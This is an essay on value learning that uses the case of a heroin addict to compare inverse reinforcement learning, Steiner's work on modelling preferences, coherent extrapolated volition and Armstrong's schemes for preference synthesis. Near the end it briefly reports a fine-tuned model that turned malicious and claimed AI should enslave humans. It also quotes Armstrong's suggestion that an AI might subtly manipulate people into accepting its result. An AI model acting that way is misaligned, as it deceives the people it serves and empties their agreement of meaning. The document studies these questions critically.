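In one scenario, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and ends up eating there. She can't simply have preferred that chain's doughnuts, because another branch was closer to where she started. If Alice knows where everything is, the program infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route around the doughnut shop, and the program can explain this as a sophisticated person avoiding temptation.

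Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgements. After seeing evidence that the character liked the café, 120 people rated explanations of these two walks, and they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. Another 71 people, who had not seen that evidence, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program's top three explanations matched theirs. In the test where the character chose doughnuts on two visits out of three, the program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of people thought he did, give or take 7 points. That range includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that most people would think he preferred the café.

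The program gets past the theorem because it rules out some kinds of people in advance. It can represent someone tempted by nearby pleasures, but not someone who loves doughnuts and walks towards the café because her friends are watching. It would probably infer that this second person prefers the café. If it were given Martin's behaviour, it would probably settle on something like B, since it does not consider C. It also equates what a person prefers with his undiscounted utility, much as Gruber and Köszegi sided with smokers' long-run preferences. These may well be good assumptions, but Evans and colleagues supplied them before the program was given any behaviour to analyse. They also judged its answers by human opinion, and they list finding an alternative standard as a priority.

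### Looking inside the head, and asking

The theorem treats a person as a black box, so an obvious response is to look inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who holds a very strong hand against a man called Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have decided from his confident manner that he must have the better hand. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action. If she were a computer program, its code would show whether she was calculating odds from the cards or reading Bob's behaviour.

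This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and the brain itself contains no such labels. Suppose a scan shows a surge of dopamine when Martin sees his friend. A defender of B would say the scan shows the cue taking over, while a defender of A would say it shows a want arising. Brain data can still rule out planners that no human brain could run, which behaviour alone can't do. But someone has to decide which brain process counts as wanting.

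Asking Martin what he wants runs into the same difficulty, because what he says is also behaviour. A and B differ on how long his words to the nurse stay true, and under C he says them because of the pressure. Believing him requires a normative assumption, which is sensible in most cases but doesn't come from the data.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) suggested combining evidence about what people do with evidence about what they approve of. Many biases affect the two differently, while the underlying preference presumably stays the same, so comparing them should help to reveal the biases. Martin disapproves of his own heroin use, which on this approach is evidence for B. But the approach still has to assume that approval is less biased than behaviour, which is false if C is true.

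### Shared human judgements and language models

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A machine could perhaps use the same assumptions.

Armstrong later described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for teaching a system to tell preferences from biases. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". The labels give the system a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then use psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia as evidence about human preferences. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. He argues that being swayed by an irrelevant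 number is formally very close to having a taste for something, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The system might then treat a psychology paper only as more human behaviour to predict, and make large mistakes in cases the labels don't cover.

Armstrong wrote this before chatbots were in common use. Current language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can easily explain why a man might delete his dealer's number. This favours the optimistic scenario, at least in familiar cases. Such a model would probably give an answer close to B if asked about Martin.

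But the answer would come from the assumptions of the people who wrote the training text and of the company that trained the model afterwards, and people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can change how people assess their own values. A language model might also learn what most people think about addicts and apply it to a willing addict, who does want the drug.

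### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Whoever picks the assumptions will get some of them wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. So it matters whether a nearly correct model of Martin leads to nearly correct conclusions about what he wants.

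Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the conclusions go wrong, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A mistake about σ, the noise in a person's choices, does no harm because it only rescales the rewards. But their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

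Suppose Martin's discount factor is 0.99, so that each day's rewards count for 0.99 of the previous day's. We change his reward function by adding 9,900 when he enters some state and subtracting 10,000 when he leaves it a day later. On the day he enters, the subtraction is worth 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900, so the two changes cancel and his behaviour stays the same. If the discount factor is 0.98, the subtraction is worth only 9,800, and he gains 100 from entering the state. An observer with the wrong discount factor can't tell whether he gains that 100. The error could be any size, because the original change could have been any size.

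This result concerns the worst case, and systems can do better in practice. For example, Google's route recommendations improved even though nobody knows travellers' exact discount rates. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the system to a set of plausible reward functions might avoid the problem, but the set would have to include the true one, and it isn't obvious how to ensure that. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ considerably.

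Some people's preferences reverse as the moment approaches, as Martin's seem to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. He divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3. Beforehand, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so he joins. Once he has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he goes home. It is then unclear whether the best policy for him is to exercise or to go home. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount this way, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy, even if its model of their behaviour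 is exactly right.

Recent work tries to improve the models of human error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases from behaviour by accounting for what people pay attention to. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a finding that irrationality can help a system infer rewards if the system models the irrationality correctly. Beth's detour illustrates how this could happen. It reveals both that doughnuts tempt her and that she would rather eat at the café, whereas a perfectly consistent person would have taken the short route and revealed less.

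Some earlier methods trust people's feedback less in situations that tend to produce bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discards the answers of people who avoided the bias, and instead adjusts for how rational each response is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that much earlier work assumes people follow a fixed policy, and it studies people who are still learning. Martin is one of them, since he has learned what happens when he keeps his friend's number.

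In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in the way a system's model assumes. If this worked on Martin, his answers would fit the assistant's model better, whichever of the three accounts its designers had built into it.

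## Preferences about how one is modelled

Designers could choose a model that describes people the way those people want to be described, instead of influencing people until their answers fit a model. Steiner argues that they should in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five blog posts about value learning. He thinks no fact about an addict's brain or behaviour settles whether the addict wants heroin. A value learner should therefore choose between the two readings of Martin by finding out which one Martin wants it to use.

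### Three ways of wanting to quit

In a talk about meta-preferences, Steiner asked what it means for a smoker to want to quit. It might mean she would take a pill that stopped her smoking, if offered one. It might mean she has certain feelings about smoking and talks about it in certain ways. Or it might mean that, if she were training a superhuman AI, she would try to change its code so that it didn't treat smoking as one of her real preferences. Steiner thinks these three have no common essence but form a pattern, and that "wants to quit" is a convenient name for it.

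They don't always occur together. Many smokers talk about quitting for years but would not take the pill. A woman might take the pill for her daughter's sake but leave the AI's code alone, because she still considers cigarettes one of the pleasures of her life. A man might change the code but refuse the pill, because he wants to beat the habit by his own efforts. Offering people the pill shows who will take it, but not how they want an AI to model their smoking.

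Only the change to the code directly expresses a modelling preference. People rarely separate wishes about how they are modelled from wishes about how they behave. Someone who says that watching random videos at midnight isn't what he really wants, and that he ought to stop, has expressed both a wish about how to interpret his evenings and a wish about how to spend them.

### Four wishes about a craving

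A person can wish to lose a craving, wish that nobody would satisfy it, wish that nobody would count it among their wants, or wish that nobody would predict it. Counting a craving means treating it as a reason to give the person what they crave. Predicting it only means expecting it and its effects, as the doctor does when she sets Martin's methadone dose.

These four invented people each have a different combination of wishes:

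| Person and desire | Lose it? | Leave it unsatisfied? | Not count it? | Not predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recovering drinker who craves alcohol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man with a taste for expensive wine who would rather have cheaper tastes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A woman who is hungry while fasting for Ramadan | No | Yes, until sunset | No | No |
| A reader who loves discovering novels for herself | No | No | No | Yes |

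The drinker wants his phone to predict that he is at risk at six o'clock on payday, so that it can suggest a way home that avoids the pub, but he doesn't want it to conclude that he would like a drink. The wine lover wishes he were content with cheaper wine, but as long as he isn't, he wants a good bottle on his birthday. The fasting woman doesn't want food at noon, but her hunger is a real want that she has chosen to put off, and an assistant that didn't count it might have no dinner ready at sunset. The reader is happy for a library to consider her tastes when it buys books, but she would hate a system that guessed her next choice.

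For any two of these wishes, at least one of these people has one without the other. The wine lover wants to lose a desire but also wants others to count and satisfy it. The fasting woman wants others to count her desire but not satisfy it, and she has no wish to lose it. The drinker wants to lose his craving and wants others to predict it, but he doesn't want anyone to satisfy or count it.

"Not counted" and "not predicted" both concern how somebody else models the person, but "not counted" matters more for choosing between readings of Martin. An engineer could easily confuse the two, because a value learner may use one model both to predict what a person will do and to infer what he wants. Suppose Martin asks his assistant not to count his Friday purchases, and it deletes them from his log. It will then stop expecting him to buy heroin on Fridays, and when the friend writes, it will fail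 to recognise the danger of showing him the message. To do what he asked, it has to keep the purchases in the log and change what it infers from them about what he wants.

The same is true of prejudice. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have racist or sexist instincts they don't want. A manager who knows she marks down applicants with foreign names would want a hiring tool trained on her decisions to predict this habit and correct for it, rather than treat it as part of what she wants in an employee.

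A person can have a preference about how they are modelled without disowning any desire. Sotala's three-year-olds, who pointed at the wrong tray, presumably had no desire for fewer treats, and they wouldn't want an observer to attribute one to them.

Some modelling preferences are about the level of detail. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar. When he thinks about dancing, he divides his day into activities, and when he thinks about sugar, he divides it into brief sensations. A system that reduced everything to sensations might conclude that he should stay at home and eat sugar continually, which he doesn't want. He also doesn't want the most detailed model possible, because it would imply that he wants whatever he does, or that he wants to follow the laws of physics.

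### Steiner's argument

*Reducing Goodhart* spreads the argument over several posts, but it comes down to this:

1. People are physical systems, with no list of their wants written anywhere inside them.
2. Several models fit the same person.
3. These models attribute different wants to that person.
4. No further fact makes one of the models the right one.
5. So a value learner should model people as they want to be modelled.

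Hardly anyone who works on value learning would dispute premise 1, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Steiner compares a person's values to the ideal gas law, which is useful within certain limits but isn't meant as fundamental physics. But a gas has a definite temperature even though no single molecule does. Wants could likewise be real features of a person that appear only at a larger scale, so premise 4 needs its own support.

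Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supplies far more models than premise 2 requires, and most of them are silly. Steiner narrows them down by what he calls competence. A preference is competent if assuming the person has it predicts their behaviour well across many situations, given how complicated the model is. Someone who reliably takes two bananas over one has a competent preference for two. If their answer depended on the order in which they heard the arguments for and against bananas, the preference would be incompetent, even if they stated it sincerely.

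Competent preferences often agree. Steiner describes dolphin trainers who rewarded their animals for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. On any sensible model, the trainers wanted a clean pool, not a pool full of scraps. Premises 2 and 3 therefore cause trouble only where sensible models disagree, as they do about Martin. Such models also disagree in milder cases, such as that of a man who takes a small risk of dying by driving to work. Either he wants above all to survive and his driving is a mistake, perhaps because everybody around him drives and he has a poor feel for statistics, or he wants something more complicated than survival.

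Premise 4 is the most controversial. A critic could say that the right model is whichever one predicts Martin best for its length, but that model might describe nerve cells and contain nothing that resembles a want. To find wants, an observer has to consider only models that treat Martin as an agent with human limits. Some sequence of movements that a human body can make would presumably cure cancer, but nobody has done it, so an observer who ignored human limits would conclude that people like cancer. Both restrictions are sensible, but the observer chooses them.

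Scanning Martin's brain wouldn't remove the need for such choices. Knowing that humans evolved helps only if we have already decided how to work out what evolved creatures want.

These replies show that several ways of finding the right model depend on earlier choices, but not that there is no right model. A fact can exist even when it is very hard to discover or to define. Steiner has said that he is mainly arguing against the assumption that people have a utility function one can check an AI's performance against. He makes a strong case against it, but premise 4 goes further. A weaker premise would be enough for most practical purposes, namely that nobody can currently show which of the sensible models is right and designers have to use one anyway.

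### From no fact to the person's own say

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. If no fact picks out a model of Martin, designers could use the one that is best for his health, the one his sister would choose or the one most people in his town would accept. The argument also needs the premise that people have some authority over how others interpret them, at least when those others will act on the interpretation.

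*Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the sequence, says that it is fine for people to want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, and that this needs no deep justification. That may be true of having the preference, but a system that acts on it, perhaps against what Martin is asking for at the time, does need a justification.

One possible justification comes from ordinary communication. *Gricean communication and meta-preferences* (Steiner, 2020) describes a driver who flashes his headlights to tell another driver to check hers. The signal works only if she understands that he flashed them on purpose and expected her to work out why. If she took it for an electrical fault, she would misunderstand him, because what he meant depends on how he intended her to take it. Steiner uses the example to explain how people model each other's models, but it also shows that people already defer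 to each other about some interpretations. The analogy is limited because Martin isn't trying to tell anyone anything when he buys heroin, so his intentions don't settle what the purchase means.

A more direct reason is that somebody's preferences will inevitably influence the choice of model. If Martin's don't, those of the engineers or their employer will, and he is the one who has to live with the result. This moral argument gives him a strong claim, but it doesn't make his wishes final when they would hurt him or somebody else.

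None of this answers the objection to relying on preferences at all, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops at length. Steiner's conclusion still relies on preferences, though these are preferences about models. A critic who thinks Martin's first-order preferences are a poor guide to his values can say the same about his preferences over models.

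A system also has to use some model of Martin to find out how he wants to be modelled, which is circular.

### Does alignment need a fact about what people want?

A critic may say that if there is no fact about what Martin wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with him, and so no alignment problem to solve.

Steiner's reply depends on how he understands Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimises for it. If schools do whatever raises scores on a 100-question test, they will end up teaching those 100 answers. People usually explain such failures by comparing the measure with what somebody truly wanted, whereas Steiner compares one reasonable model of what people want with others. When a system optimises hard for one model, the results are often bad according to the others.

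By this standard, alignment can fail even if nobody has a single set of true values. An AI that turned the solar system into paperclips would fail under every reasonable model of anybody. Similarly, there may be no exact number of hairs that separates bald men from the rest, but a man with no hair is bald.

The reply is less convincing about Martin. Handing him heroin gives him what he wants under some reasonable models of him but not others, so it is unclear why doing so would be a failure. Steiner can answer that an assistant fails Martin if it models him in a way he objects to. But this answer doesn't cover an addict who has never thought about how anyone models him. Steiner then has to accept either that two assistants could treat that addict in opposite ways without either being misaligned, or that something besides the addict's own preferences determines whether an assistant is misaligned.

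### Inner parts instead of models

Talk of rival models may be a needlessly complicated way of saying that people have conflicting parts. If a runaway trolley will kill several people unless a bystander diverts it towards one, the bystander wants to save lives but also wants not to kill. This conflict explains why the choice is hard, without any mention of models.

Steiner accepts that much of what he says could be rephrased in this way, but he doesn't think the parallel goes very deep. One can describe a thermostat with several models, and nobody supposes that the models are little agents negotiating inside it. The bystander's two wants don't negotiate either, for example by agreeing to send the trolley one way for a while in exchange for sending it the other way afterwards. People who talk about inner parts usually imagine a couple of dozen fairly distinct characters, whereas Steiner imagines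 something like ten thousand overlapping descriptions, only some of which contain anything like a character.

The idea of inner parts fits some of Martin's behaviour rather well. When he deletes the friend's number, he behaves like one person hiding temptation from another. But describing him as a part that wants heroin and a part that wants to quit assumes that some of him wants heroin. This rules out the second reading, on which he doesn't want it at all. If an assistant then looks for a compromise between the parts, it counts the craving, which he asked it not to do.

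The AI could give the craving very few votes. When somebody raised the idea of inner agents after his talk, Steiner said one could imagine a parliament in which the agents' shares of the vote gradually change. He doubted this would work, because people sometimes change in sudden jumps. Even if it did, somebody would have to set the shares, and Martin would have preferences about those too.

### Caution when models disagree

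How boldly a system should act may depend on whether premise 4 is true. Steiner imagines ten models of a person's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. Suppose all ten rate an ordinary dinner at 7.

| | Strange meal | Ordinary dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the models | 2 | 7 |
| The tenth model | 1,000 | 7 |
| Average | 101.8 | 7 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 7 |
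| Average minus standard deviation | −197.6 | 7 |

A system that averages the ratings serves the strange meal, because that meal's average is (9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8. A system that uses the lowest rating, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement such as the standard deviation, serves the ordinary dinner. Steiner favours cautious rules like these. Models based on the same past meals tend to agree about familiar food but can differ widely about anything unusual. A system that searches for the highest average will therefore tend to choose options that one model has mistakenly rated highly.

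Averaging would make sense if one of the ten models were correct and each were equally likely to be it, because the average would then be the expected value of the meal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* handles ambiguous behaviour similarly, by assigning probabilities to different models of a person. Steiner thinks this is the wrong kind of uncertainty. If no model is the correct one, 101.8 isn't the expected value of anything, and designers are free to use another rule. He thinks people would want a cautious rule, one that doesn't let a system act because one way of modelling them gives a very favourable answer while other reasonable ways give an unclear one.

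Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, explains the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with a promise. You may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, and you have since learned that Fred has much better policies. In one version, you can't remember what you said, so a witness could help. In the other, you remember every word, but you were fairly drunk and your words were ambiguous, so it is a borderline case of promising and a witness could tell you nothing more.

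Williams describes several ways of deciding what to do in borderline cases, and they don't all favour caution. On the view he defends at most length, you may do anything that isn't definitely wrong, but a moral person will choose an option that is definitely permissible if there is one. All ten models rate the ordinary dinner as decent, so this view supports serving it. Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. Someone who held that view could call the strange meal wonderful to degree 0.1 and poor to degree 0.9, and value it at 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 2, which is 101.8 again. Premise 4 therefore allows caution but doesn't require it. The reason for caution is that people want it, and an adventurous eater might not.

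Caution can also be justified without premise 4. A rating of 1,000 out of 10 is almost certainly an error. Even someone who believed that one of the models was correct would expect the highest of many unreliable ratings to be too high, and could correct for that.

A better test would be an unusual option that might really be wonderful. Steiner doubts that there are many. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he denies that an indescribable heaven lies in the strange situations where models of our preferences disagree. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down there. That is plausible for a galaxy rebuilt according to one model's calculations, but less so for ordinary novelty. Models of a woman who has heard only pop songs might disagree wildly about whether she would love a string quartet, and a very cautious system would never play her one. New technology will also put people in situations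 where every option is unfamiliar, and a rule of staying with the familiar gives little help there.

It doesn't help Martin on a Friday evening either. In accounts A (changing wants) and C (pushed into treatment), heroin is worth +1 to him that evening and treatment −1. In B (hijacked by cues), heroin is worth −1 and treatment +1. Heroin averages 1/3 across the three accounts and treatment −1/3, so a rule that uses the average favours heroin. The lowest rating is −1 for both, so a cautious rule that uses the lowest rating can't choose between them. If Martin asks the assistant to model him according to B, it can set A and C aside, and both rules then favour treatment.

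### Coherent extrapolated volition

An earlier proposal gave people a say in how an AI should interpret them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree. He added two conditions: "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted".

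Yudkowsky uses the second of those phrases, arbitrarily by his own account, for the ability of the whole process to rewrite or replace itself, even though the phrase sounds like a modelling preference. The modelling preference is in "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means that the AI should consider only the desires a person would want it to consider. Before it determines what a man called Fred wants, it has to determine whether Fred wants a given desire included.

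Yudkowsky's example of how this might work is Fred, who has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of what Fred wants. Fred hasn't asked for this and would presumably object at the moment, but the AI relies on what he would say after becoming more like the person he hopes to be.

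Martin's wish to be free of his craving could exclude heroin in the same way, and more easily, because he already says on Mondays that he wants this. But Yudkowsky warned people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes in everyday life beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering for other people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thought, his friends should accept his answer. Martin would readily agree on Monday that the assistant should ignore his craving, but on Friday he has heard the argument and disagrees.

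Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less evidence to heed an objection than to grant a wish. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. His caution resembles Steiner's, but Yudkowsky worried about how far the extrapolated person is from the present one, whereas Steiner worries about disagreement between models of the same person.

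Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete within two days of writing it and left the correction in the text. He had confused a process for asking people what kind of future they want with a description of a pleasant future. He moved his rules about yes and no to the description, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

He also considered people who don't want a machine to predict them, perhaps because it has no immortal soul. If the AI found that humanity felt this way, it would stop. But it could find this out only by predicting people successfully, so it would already have done what they objected to. A wish that a craving not be counted doesn't have this problem, since a system can learn about the craving and then give it no weight.

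Yudkowsky agreed with Steiner that a person's wants can't be read off directly. Somebody has to define a procedure that takes knowledge about a person and produces an account of their wishes, and in 2004 Yudkowsky could describe the central step only as "something complicated". Language models have made part of this easier because they are good at putting into words how people want to be modelled. But Steiner complains that they can't easily change how they model someone just by reading such a description.

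Training on people's choices can make things worse. *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites a language model that engineers trained to write insecure code. The model generalised from this training to malicious behaviour, and its outputs even included claims that AI should enslave humans. Hardly anyone would want a system to generalise from their choices in that way, but nothing in the training ruled it out. The paper introduces an automated method that finds a small number of dimensions behind a large set of choices, and uses them both to constrain what a model learns and to organise the feedback requested from people. The aim is to express a model's inferences in ordinary language so that people can edit them. If a model inferred that Martin likes heroin on Fridays, he could cross that out, but somebody would still have to decide what else in the model should change as a result.

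## How higher-order preferences could change what is learned

If Martin crosses out "likes heroin on Fridays" in a written model of himself, the system still has to explain six years of purchases, so it needs a rule for how his edit changes what it infers from them. Armstrong proposed one rule in 2016 and a more elaborate one in 2019. Steiner described a third approach, in which the system uses what it has learned about a person to choose a better model of them, then learns again using that model.

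### A correction that the person controls

Armstrong's first scheme, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, starts from revealed preferences and corrects them:

what a person wants = what their choices reveal + bias term

The bias term depends only on the person's higher-order preferences. If Martin disowned nothing, the term would be zero, and the system would infer that he wants whatever he buys. Because he disowns his craving for heroin, the term cancels the value that the system would otherwise infer from his purchases of it.

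People can disown an influence on their decisions, such as prejudice or worry. They can also want their decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time. Armstrong lists both but says the distinction isn't sharp, since someone who keeps abandoning plans is letting the mere passage of time influence their decisions.

Higher-order preferences overrule lower-order ones. A polite guest who always leaves the largest slice of cake has a first-order preference for the second-largest. She may also have a second-order preference that her choices shouldn't depend on options she doesn't take, which would make her good manners a bias. But she probably has a third-order preference that exempts manners from this rule, so the system leaves her choice of cake alone. Armstrong allows only one further order, because a longer series might not converge.

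To keep the system from manipulating people, he suggests it work only from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. It would then infer what the person wanted during that year, not what they want now. This is a problem for Martin, who enrolled at the clinic a few weeks ago, because most of the year's record comes from before he tried to quit.

Revealed preferences are also an awkward starting point because real choices don't follow a single reward function. A system that assumes they do needs absurd explanations to make the choices fit. Armstrong jokes about a person having to tell the system that the position of Venus doesn't affect their feelings about cigarettes. The bias term has to remove all these explanations as well as the person's actual biases.

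The most serious problem is that strict precedence ignores the strength of preferences. Armstrong noticed this himself, giving the example that wanting to procrastinate less is good, but not if it takes away too much of someone's imagination. He didn't see how to weigh the two, so he let a third-order preference for imagination overrule part of the second-order one. Strict precedence also gives people an incentive to restate their wishes as higher-order preferences. On Friday Martin could say that he doesn't want to be someone who disowns his cravings. That is a preference about a second-order preference, so it would overrule his wish on Monday to be rid of the craving, even if he said it only because of the craving.

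### Adding up partial preferences

By 2018 Armstrong was using weights. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he argued that earlier attempts to resolve human values had failed because people wanted an elegant result. He aimed for an adequate result, which must not be disastrous by the person's current values and must give any strong value a strong influence unless other values oppose it.

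The 2019 version starts from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison that someone makes in their own mind between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, or walking down an alley where they might be mugged rather than avoiding it. Armstrong looks for these comparisons inside the mind because behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants. He says openly that counting them as preferences is a normative assumption. The synthesis then works roughly like this:

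1. Collect the person's partial preferences, using short hypothetical questions to fill the gaps, and give each a weight for how strongly the person holds it.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person has never considered.
3. Take the person's preferences about the synthesis itself, combine them by a default method, and use the result to adjust the method.
4. Use the adjusted method to combine the remaining higher-order preferences, starting from the highest, and let each level raise or lower the weights of those below it.
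5. Add up the first-order preferences according to their final weights.

Step 3 gives people some control over the rules. Philosophers, for example, might want higher-order preferences to count for more than usual. Armstrong applies the default method at this step even to preferences that reject the default, since the system needs some way to begin.

In the 2018 version, Armstrong lets disowning reduce a preference's weight to zero but no further, because disowning a wish doesn't imply having the opposite one. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" disowns the wish to be slim but doesn't thereby wish to be fat. If Martin disowns his craving completely, it stops counting in favour of heroin, but the system doesn't treat him as hating heroin. Any reason to keep heroin away from him has to come from other preferences, such as his wish to stay healthy.

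Adding preferences up tends to produce compromises. Armstrong imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies who combines charity work with aggressive online gaming. He doubts that addition suits preferences about what kind of person to be. Suppose Martin wants to be both a reliable brother and a good friend, and we score each out of 10. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum as 5 and 5. Armstrong suggests a smooth minimum for such preferences, which stays close to the lowest score and so favours 5 and 5. He is less sure what should happen when someone disowns such a preference. The system might change the level at which the preference counts as satisfied instead of removing it.

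### Comparing the two schemes on one craving

Suppose Martin's craving for heroin has a weight of 6 and his health a weight of 4, and that they conflict on Friday. Before any correction, the craving outweighs his health. Under the 2016 scheme, if Martin disowns the craving even slightly, its weight drops to 0 and his health takes priority.

The 2019 scheme doesn't give a formula for how much disowning reduces a weight. A simple choice is to let *s* be the strength of the disowning, from 0 to 1, and multiply the craving's weight by (1 − *s*). Health then outweighs the craving when 6(1 − *s*) is less than 4, or when *s* is above 1/3.

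| Strength of disowning (*s*) | Craving under strict precedence | Craving under weighting | Which wins under weighting (health = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | Heroin |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.4 | Heroin |
| 1/3 | 0 | 4 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | Health |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Health |

Strict precedence gives the more worrying answer in the second row. Many people feel slightly guilty about wine, television or a second helping, but few would want a system to conclude that they don't want these things at all. Armstrong's 2019 agenda says that a vague wish to meet some formal standard needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim could therefore survive, whereas strict precedence would remove it as soon as he disowned it. But Huck's sense of duty isn't vague, so the outcome depends on weights that nobody knows how to measure.

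Under weighting, people with the strongest cravings have to disown them most firmly, and they may be the least able to do so consistently. If Martin's craving had a weight of 20, he would have to disown it with a strength above 0.8 before health won. Suppose instead that the craving has a weight of 6, and that he disowns it with a strength of 0.8 on Monday but defends it with a strength of 0.5 on Friday. If the system subtracts one from the other, *s* is 0.3, the craving keeps a weight of 4.2, and heroin wins narrowly.

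Even when health outweighs the craving, the craving may still influence what the system does. At *s* = 0.5 it has a weight of 3, so if two treatments were equally good for Martin's health, the system would prefer the one that felt more like heroin. He asked it not to count the craving at all, and only *s* = 1 does that. Weighting works best for someone who wants a desire to count for less. The 2016 scheme is closer to what Martin asked for, provided that something stops it from treating every passing regret in the same way.

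### Preferences that refer to themselves

The preference "I want my values to be simple" is itself simple. Suppose it has a weight of 2, and the system gives every simple preference a bonus equal to half of that weight. Its weight rises to 3, which increases the bonus, so the weight then rises to 4.5 and 6.75, although the person feels no more strongly about simplicity than before. The preference "I want my values to be complex" is also simple, so it would undermine itself.

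Armstrong prevents most of these loops by restricting what each preference can apply to. In the 2018 version, a preference can't endorse itself. In the 2019 version, each higher-order preference applies only to preferences below it. A person can ask the system to give simple preferences extra weight but can't ask for the final result to be simple.

These restrictions exclude some things that people want. Armstrong mentions total utilitarians, who believe that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Some of them would much prefer a system that follows this view completely to one that follows it 99.99% of the time. Similarly, a drinker who has resolved never to touch alcohol again may much prefer a synthesis of their preferences that always rules out drinking to one that rules it out 99.99% of the time.

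Two preferences can also refer to each other. On Monday Martin tells the system to ignore whatever he says about his wants while he is craving. On Friday he tells it to ignore whatever he says at the clinic. The method in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* puts such preferences in every possible order, lets each one adjust the weights of those after it, and averages the results. Suppose Monday's instruction has a weight of 3, Friday's has a weight of 2, and each fully disowns the other:

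| Order | Monday's instruction | Friday's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's first | 3 | 0, because 2 − 3 is below zero |
| Friday's first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The method always gives an answer, and it gives the stronger instruction more weight. But under this method the system has to follow two incompatible instructions in a ratio of two to one, which neither version of Martin asked for. Armstrong himself says there is no real insight in this part of the mathematics.

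A more ordinary kind of self-reference is the urge not to be told what one wants. If a machine told Martin that he truly preferred to live quietly near his sister, he might reject the idea just because a machine had said it. Armstrong thinks nearly everyone has this urge to some degree. In 2018 he suggested that if someone would object equally to every possible answer, the system could ignore the objection, and otherwise it could look for the answer they would object to least. In 2019 he suggested letting people help construct the result. He also said that if the result were pretty safe, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more, which seems right. People's agreement would also stop being evidence that the synthesis was accurate, because they would have been manipulated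 into agreeing either way.

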